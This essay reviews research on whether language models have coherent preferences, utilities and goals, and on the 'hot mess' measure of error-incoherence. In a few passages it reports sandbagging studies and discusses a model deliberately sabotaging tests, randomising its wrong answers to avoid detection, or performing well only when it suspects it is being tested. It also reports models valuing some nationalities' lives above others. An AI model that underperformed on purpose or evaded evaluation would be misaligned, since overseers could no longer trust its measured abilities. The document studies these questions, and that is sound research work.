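Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some would happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others to the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and each outcome appeared both as A and as B. The answers are stated preferences, since the model never faces the consequences of its choice.

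The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so a program selected the questions. It started with a random set of pairs and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. It then favoured new pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which describes how much the utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. In their formula, known as a Thurstonian model, the fluctuations are independent and follow bell curves. The probability that the system picks x over y is then:

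P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The denominator is 1, so the system picks the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, the denominator is 2 and the probability falls to 69%. The researchers find the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, then check how well these predict comparisons left out of the fit. Contradictory choices make the fit worse, but unlike the tests that economists apply to shopping records, this procedure has no point at which a system fails.

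### Cycles, gambles and free answers

The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and checked whether the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of these sets would form a cycle. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the utilities fitted to their choices more accurately predicted choices left out of the fitting.

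This is good evidence of preference coherence, but a system could pass these tests without having a goal. A program could score every description by how good it sounds and pick the one with the higher score. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly, yet the program would do nothing to bring any outcome about. A language model could plausibly calculate such a score, because it has learned from many human opinions about poverty, asteroids and money. Mazeika and colleagues argue that coherence counts against the view that models merely parrot biases from their training data. It does count against haphazard parroting, but a system that had absorbed a fairly consistent set of opinions would be coherent too.

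The results on gambles are more impressive. The researchers fitted utilities to gambles in the same way as to other outcomes, then compared them with the gambles' expected utilities. The average difference between the two was smaller in larger models. The method doesn't force them to agree, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing between utilities from gambles, while a Thurstonian fit derives it from how often a system's choice between the same two options varies. The agreement also extended to events whose probabilities the models had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. So in the larger models the fitted numbers behave somewhat like utilities in the decision theorist's sense, and carry more information than a ranking. The scoring program could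 match these results only if it took account of probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental values, where a system values one state because it leads to another. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0. If the first starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers calculated it with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the method does not produce the pattern automatically.

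One of their findings fits less well with a single stable utility function. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and various larger or smaller sums later, GPT-4o made choices that closely followed a hyperbolic curve. On this curve, a payment's present value is its amount divided by 1 + k × delay. If k is 0.1 per month, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the system takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,150 is worth about $479 today and the $1,000 about $455, so the system prefers to wait for the larger one. An agent that discounted like this at every date would plan to wait, then change its mind when the year was over. Mazeika and colleagues note that people also tend to discount hyperbolically, and treat the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

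The researchers also looked for utilities inside the networks. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity. Probes that used only the activations for a single outcome could predict its fitted utility, and in the largest models they explained the choices almost as well as the ordinary fit did. This shows that the network contains information about the utilities, but not whether it uses that information to make choices.

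Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, far more often than they would by picking at random from a long list. This shows that the utilities carry over to a different kind of question. But the model still only names a painting, which the scoring program could also do.

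### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model may deny such preferences when asked directly, so the researchers think uncovering them takes many comparisons.

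No answer from the model contains the ratio of ten to one. The researchers first fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country X:

U(N, X) = a(X) × ln N + b(X)

They then worked out how many people from one country have the same utility as a given number from another. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth N American lives, where ln N = 2.3, so N is about 10. If a is 0.5 for both countries, the same gap in b gives ln N = 4.6, so N is about 100. The exchange rate depends heavily on how strongly the model responds to the number of people. A model that reacted mostly to the name of the country and barely to the number would get an enormous exchange rate, but it might be more accurate to say that it ignores the number than that it values one group a hundred times as highly.

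Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the assembly's answers to the forced choices. Its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility outcome fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The researchers take the small drop as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after the training, although the connection between utilities and open-ended answers was already weak in a model this small.

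### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

When models had no clear preference, they often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to pick option A regardless of which outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which the fit treats as near-indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment with an example. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever was labelled "A". It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. On their reading, the model has no strong preference at $3,000 and has learned to express this by always answering "A". They also found that utilities fitted the choices of many models much better after averaging over the two orders.

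The example is persuasive up to a point, because a model that responded only to position would not have switched at $1,000 and $10,000. But the better fit doesn't show that choosing by position reflects indifference. Averaging over both orders would also improve the fit if the position effect had nothing to do with indifference. Averaging can also hide how much position matters. Suppose one model picks x every time x comes first and 20% of the time when x comes second, and another picks x 60% of the time in either order. Both average 60%, so they get the same utilities, but they will behave quite differently in any real situation, where the options come in some order.

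Always answering "A" could also indicate a preferential gap. A slightly better offer would distinguish a gap from indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, it would have a gap, and no single utility for the car would describe its choices. Sums of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to settle this. The 146 ladders of outcomes in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) would suit a finer test. Each has a middle version, three versions that progressively weaken one relevant property, and three that strengthen it.

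Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make a broader criticism of such questionnaires. They tested five leading models of the time on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. In some versions they reversed the order of the answer scale, which ran between "not at all important" and "very important", and in others they asked for a number instead of the full text of the answer. These changes shouldn't affect anybody's opinions, but they often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone using the survey to decide which country a model resembled might therefore have got a different result from a different version.

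Khan and colleagues also report that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may say that it is indifferent. A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm value, especially if the researchers convert it into an exchange rate. But a model might choose "indifferent" because that is the respectable answer to a question about American and Nigerian lives, and still favour one group whenever it has to decide. The two formats measure different things, and a system that has to allocate scarce medicines will face something closer to the forced choice.

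Mazeika and colleagues had themselves tested some changes to the questions. They translated them into six other languages, introduced typing errors, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated throughout. This counts in their favour, but a high correlation across very different outcomes is compatible with large changes among similar ones. A model that always ranks an asteroid impact far below a kayak will have correlated utilities even if its order of countries changes from one test to the next. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models do change how they rank countries depending on the deployment context.

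### Offering models what they prefer

If a fitted utility function describes what a model is trying to bring about, the model should work harder when its work will lead to an outcome it ranks highly. The scoring program would not, because its scores affect only which description it picks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this prediction on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

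They began by fitting Thurstonian utilities in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 for any model and area. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, most of the preferences were sensible. Models preferred saving more lives to fewer, people to animals, and elephants to cockroaches. But they valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, much as in the earlier research.

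The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. They described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, which was from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, compared each pair of entries in both orders and judged them by majority vote.

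Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test several other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Combinations with a clear effect in the expected direction |
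|---|---|---|
| Promise a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Stress how important it is to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Call the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Promise a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | Not given as a count |

The judges were responding to real differences in the text. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer and proposed more concrete remedies. When the prompt promised a preferred outcome, they were fewer than 2 words longer, and no measured feature of the writing changed reliably on any task.

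### Could a motive have gone unnoticed?

Even an agent with a utility function would not always work harder for a better prize. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60% but lowers its utility by 1. The effort is worthwhile if 0.2 times the value of the prize is more than 1, so the prize must be worth more than 5. This agent would make the effort for a prize worth 8 but not for one worth 2. It would work equally hard for any two prizes worth more than 5, and if effort did not lower its utility, it would do its best for any prize.

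Zhou and Ackerman have good evidence against this explanation. Entries written for a preferred outcome were no better than entries written with the standard prompt, winning 48.6% of the time. Stressing the importance of the task easily improved on the standard prompt, so the models were not already doing their best. A larger difference in utility between the two prizes didn't produce a larger difference in quality. Even promising to save 1,000 lives did not produce better entries than promising nothing. The result was similar when the models could reason at length before writing their essays.

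The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and this is harder to rule out. They wrote worse entries when the sponsor would pay for something harmful, so the promise had some effect. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and a model could write a worse entry in response to a harmful phrase without expecting anyone to spend money. The experiment has no promised benefit that does improve the work, so we can't tell whether models are indifferent to these particular outcomes or whether no promise would have motivated them in this setting. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research on offering models a tip for a correct answer, and such an offer might provide the missing comparison.

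The result is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that outcomes a model ranks highly in a questionnaire will act as incentives when it writes. At the top of the confidence interval, the overall advantage is less than four percentage points, compared with almost 27 for direct encouragement. The result is only weak evidence against the claim that models have goals, because a model might have a goal outside the four areas or pursue its preferences by means other than better writing. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge this, and they did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

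Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had already examined a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They were interested in sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. They reason that a model can't sandbag strategically in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Researchers in earlier experiments had often told models how to act, so obedience could explain the results. (Two of Slama's colleagues, Christopher Summerfield and Lennart Luettgau, had made a similar complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*.) Slama and colleagues instead measured which entities a model preferred, then tested whether these preferences affected its behaviour when nobody had asked it to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and pattern of refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on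 task performance were mixed or absent.

These findings suggest that a preference measured by questionnaire is more likely to affect a model's behaviour when the model is again choosing between similar options than when it has to make an effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, but that seems too reassuring for systems that give advice or allocate resources. A model that recommended one charity over another because of its country would do harm even if it had no desire to help that country and never worked harder to help it.

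Even choices don't always predict behaviour in another setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would play games with payoffs for themselves, a partner and the environment. It compared predictions with behaviour only in the final round, when players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's and the environment's payoffs varied by game and model.

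### Inferring costs from medical decisions

Researchers can give models decisions to make and infer which preferences would explain their choices, rather than asking them which outcomes they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with simplified medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how likely the patient was to have the illness.

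They needed both answers because beliefs and preferences can produce the same decision. A model that rules out heart disease may think it very unlikely, or may not mind missing it. If p is the model's probability that the patient is ill, its options have these expected costs:

| Decision | Expected cost | With a false alarm costing 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm | 1 − p |
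| Rule it out | p × cost of a missed illness | 4p |
| Defer | cost of deferral | 0.5 |

With these costs, the best decision is to diagnose the illness when p is above 50%, rule it out when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. We can also infer the costs from the thresholds. If a model starts diagnosing the illness at 50%, deferral must cost it half as much as a false alarm. If it stops ruling the illness out at 12.5%, a missed illness must cost it 0.5 / 0.125 = 4 times as much as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues used a statistical version of this calculation that allows for some randomness in the decisions. It identifies only the ratios between costs, since doubling all the costs and allowing for twice as much randomness would lead to the same predicted behaviour.

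For each model, they then counted how often its actual decision was the best one given its stated probability and the inferred costs. They found substantial but imperfect consistency. The inferred costs also described the models' decisions substantially better than the costs the models reported. Some of this advantage arises because the researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions. Still, the models' reports of how they weigh a missed illness against a false alarm were a poor guide to what they do.

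A more demanding test is whether the inferred costs predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a hospital thinks that a missed illness is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and tells the model in the table to use that figure. If the model complies and its beliefs stay the same, it should now rule out the illness only below about 5.6%. Yamin and colleagues simulated such changes, calculated how much the decisions should improve by the hospital's standards, and compared this with the actual improvement after giving the model the new instruction. They report that inferred costs help predict this improvement, even for models that are not fully consistent. However, all the models had trouble adopting the costs in their instructions.

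This result gives the clearest support so far for attributing something like a utility function. The inferred costs help to predict behaviour under changed conditions, which is what Lucas wanted from the fixed parts of an economic model. However, the support covers only a few medical decisions and only changes to the costs. If the costs represent what a model is trying to avoid, they should also stay the same when the model receives a better estimate of the probability of illness, since only its beliefs have changed.

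Some shopping assistants use a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for something, then fit a utility function to the estimates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates are consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and the flights cost $200 and $180. The first is a better deal by $30, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper before the user was indifferent. When the researchers asked six models directly for this price cut, for flights, apartments and hotels, the answers showed large and persistent inconsistencies with the separate valuations. This is a warning for anyone building such an assistant, but the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so it isn't evidence about whether they have a utility function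 of their own.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these experiments, the choices had no consequences for the models. A model can say that it would rather have a kayak than a horse without getting either. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on whichever they chose. They call these choices revealed preferences, and define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of tasks, which leaves open whether a model enjoys anything.

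In the first experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as 10 items or 20. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tasks required the same amount of text, so a general preference for less writing would not explain the difference.

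The second experiment used 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues constructed from what models write when they are free to write anything. Almost every model preferred the leisure questions. Models also favoured explaining concepts, and tended to avoid making ethical judgements and recommending products. A further analysis found that they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from different industries. They favoured scientific and technical work over real estate, though they agreed with one another less than in the second experiment.

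Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models, and built them into their formula:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ − β₂ + α)))

Here β₁ and β₂ are the ratings of the two tasks, and α is the model's bias toward the task listed first. Suppose α is 1 and a model rates explaining a concept 0.5 higher than recommending a product. If the explanation comes first, the model chooses it 82% of the time. If the recommendation comes first, the model chooses the recommendation 62% of the time, despite its lower rating. Comparing the two orders lets the researchers recover the ratings. But someone who knew only the ratings would predict the wrong choice in the second case, so the ratings are only part of such a model's policy.

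These results are better evidence of stable preferences than a questionnaire about kayaks, because they concern what models actually do and the same tendencies appear in models from ten companies. But they also fit the scoring program quite well. A model might choose "leisure" questions because they resemble text it readily produces, and avoid unwelcome truths because training has discouraged answers that upset people. Neither explanation requires the model to look ahead to the work and choose the task for the sake of doing it.

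The researchers could test this by keeping the task descriptions the same and changing what follows from the choice. They might tell the model that a separate program will do whichever task it picks, leaving the model to do the other. A model that was choosing what to do would then switch to picking the alphabetical sorting so that it could work on the metaphors, while one that was responding only to the descriptions would still pick the metaphors.

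A forced choice between two tasks also can't reveal whether a model would rather do neither. *do llms have stable preferences*, a forum post about a similar experiment, deals with this by including "do nothing" among the options and setting its rating at zero. A task's rating is then positive if the model tends to choose it over doing nothing, and negative if the model tends to decline it when it can.

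## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger language models than in smaller ones. This fits a common expectation that more capable AI systems will pursue their goals more consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, suspects instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he calls the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

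His main example is people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet have goals that conflict and change, and often sabotage themselves. He also thinks that when language models behave unexpectedly, they have usually done something ill-conceived that depends on chance or on small details of the prompt, and are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

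If he is right, any harm AI causes is likely to be more like an industrial accident. An incoherent system would show its faults at every stage of development, whereas one that coherently pursued a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with people's interests, then act against them.

### A ranking of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Some of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

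One group ranked living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had three parts. It asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does well on all three, but a person who successfully combines a job, a family and a choir does well on the last and badly on the first. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that raters may mistake actions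 they don't understand for incoherence, so a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its actions.

The rankings therefore show that a small group of experts found the behaviour of smarter entities harder to summarise with one simple goal. This is some evidence about how useful such a summary would be for an advanced AI system, but much weaker evidence that the system would work against itself.

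Even a real loss of coherence might not make a system less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% coherently would have an effective capability of 30.

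People can destroy an anthill without having a consistent set of goals, as one reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out. The reader thought Sohl-Dickstein was arguing that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one, and called this obviously wrong, but Sohl-Dickstein makes no claim that strong. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub recommends asking how much influence a system has over its environment instead of how coherent it is.

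### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with a measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many copies of a model, each trained separately. Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated attempts by a single trained model. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

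error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, they add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If a model always answers B, its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks an option at random, its average answer is 1/4 for each option. The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each individual answer is the same squared distance from the average, so the variance is also 0.75 and the error-incoherence is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.5.

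The paper's main results use logarithms instead of squared distances. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researchers replace zero probabilities with about one in a trillion. With this measure, random answers score close to 1:

| The model's answers when A is correct | Error-incoherence, squared distances | Error-incoherence, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 0 |
| B 90% of the time, otherwise A | 0.10 | 0.11 |
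| B, C or D at random, never A | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Any of the four at random | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D at random | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes have no pattern.

In programming tasks, if a model's program passes a certain test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore p, the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed.

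### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each task. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three attempts with each of ten random sets of example questions, so the variance reflects the choice of examples as well as chance. In the main results, the Anthropic and OpenAI models could express uncertainty by giving a probability for every option.

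Error-incoherence rose with the average length of the models' reasoning and, in software repairs, with the number of actions they took. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that errors on long tasks tend to come mainly from variance.

The models also reasoned for longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning.

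*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long argument could plausibly support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

The researchers also made models reason for longer by raising the reasoning limit that developers can set. This slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning itself therefore seems unlikely to make errors inconsistent. Instead, a model may reason for longer when it runs into trouble, and those attempts may then end in different ways. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a higher limit helps because it gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

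Combining several attempts lowered error-incoherence much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging did not change the bias, but it divided the variance by the group size. For example, if bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, error-incoherence is 0.75. With groups of four, the variance falls to 0.15 and error-incoherence to about 0.43.

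This works for answers to questions, but if an agent has deleted a file, averaging over other attempts can't undo the deletion. Voting may not help agents much even when they can restart a task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that taking the majority result from several runs improved the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most two percentage points.

### Does scale make errors less consistent?

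The clearest test of scale used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with scale, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with scale at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed broadly the same pattern, except that error-incoherence did not rise for Llama 3 on the hardest questions.

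Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. They take this to mean that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But these networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance reflects differences between runs from different starting positions, not between repeated attempts at one task.

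On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results. By his count, coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He also rejected the lesson from the small networks, arguing that the smallest ones were biased because they lacked ability, so the disappearance of that bias is little evidence about whether a very capable system would have the wrong goal.

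In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points. They thought the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post says that the relationship with intelligence is inconsistent.

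The experiments give good reason to doubt that scale alone will make every remaining error systematic, but they don't show that more capable models are less coherent.

### The size of the error and its composition

RobertM's main objection is that a share of error doesn't measure how much error there is. He imagines a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. The model hardly ever goes wrong, but its error-incoherence is almost 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question usually scores 0.

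A programming model shows how the measure can rise while everything that worries us is falling:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 20% | 80% |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The two models have the same variance, so the stronger one is just as predictable as the weaker one. The stronger model's error-incoherence is four times as high only because its bias has almost disappeared. A user deciding whether to rely on the model should therefore look at total error first.

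The composition of the error matters more for deciding how to reduce it. Combining attempts reduces variance, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The distinction also matters when developers run a thousand copies of a model, because random failures will be scattered among the copies, while a systematic failure may happen in all of them at once.

Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their experiments matched what people wanted reasonably well, which they acknowledge is an important limit on their evidence about goals. If developers train a model on a faulty objective, greater capability could remove the model's random errors and leave it pursuing that objective precisely. They expect bias towards the faulty objective to dominate in such cases, and conclude that preventing faulty objectives deserves relatively more attention.

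### Can a system with a goal give varying answers?

A commenter on RobertM's post defended the measure as evidence about goals. An AI system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong goal will generally know the best way to pursue that goal and take it, so its failures should be consistent. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin on level after level failed in this way. If a capable system's failures are mostly inconsistent, that counts against a wrong goal as the explanation. The commenter considered the paper's evidence extremely weak but thought it pointed in the right direction.

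The argument is reasonable, but variation has other explanations. Someone who wants to win at rock-paper-scissors should choose at random, because an opponent could exploit a pattern. Another commenter gave the example of creative writing, where a writer may want a different story each time.

A system can also pursue the same goal in different ways. Suppose a warehouse robot picks one of three routes at random and always reaches the dock. Its behaviour varies a lot if we measure the route, but not at all if we measure only where the parcel ends up. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure the consistency of an agent's results separately from the consistency of its steps. Hägele and colleagues' error measures concern results, so a harmless change of route would not affect them.

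Deliberate sabotage is a more serious problem. A model with the goal of failing a test undetected might avoid the correct answer and choose randomly among the others. Its error-incoherence would be 0.63 on the logarithmic measure (see the first table), even though it pursued a single goal throughout. A deceptive model could also perform well whenever it suspected a test. RobertM points out that its errors might then look random and harmless when researchers measured them.

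*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) adds ambiguity and indifference to the list of explanations. A model may interpret an unclear question differently from one attempt to the next, or it may have no preference between the options and pick one arbitrarily.

Low variance doesn't show that a system has a goal either. A program that always answers B has no variance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) requires a coherent policy to give the same verdict when irrelevant details change and a different verdict when a decisive detail changes. The program meets only the first condition.

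### Tests on later models

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference by writing 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely give answers from two different groups. A model that always said it had no preference would count as consistent.

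They measured the spread with entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they split evenly between two incompatible positions. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had an average H of 0.06, which corresponds to about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions.

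Graham and colleagues designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that its results prove the models coherent. The test did find such contradictions in models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, using methods that other researchers had published. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of its identity. Another version, which had supposedly adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" A tendency to mention Hitler explains this better than a stable persona with its own goals.

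Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with scale.

Results on longer tasks are more mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts but not others, while for Sol this share was only 7% to 8%. Luna failed all three attempts on 14% to 26% of cases, and Sol's share was only 2 to 7 percentage points lower. Sol's failures on this task were therefore more consistent than Luna's.

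Rabanser and colleagues found less improvement when they tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than their overall measure of reliability, which combines consistency with other qualities, such as how well an agent handles faulty tools. Their formula for the consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. Consistency can therefore fall as an agent's success rate rises from zero to one half, and should rise again if the agent becomes dependable.

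### Two senses of coherence

Preference cycles become rarer in larger models, but errors on hard questions do not become more consistent. These findings are compatible because preference coherence is measured across choices between different pairs of options, while error-incoherence is measured across repeated attempts at the same task, and a system can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

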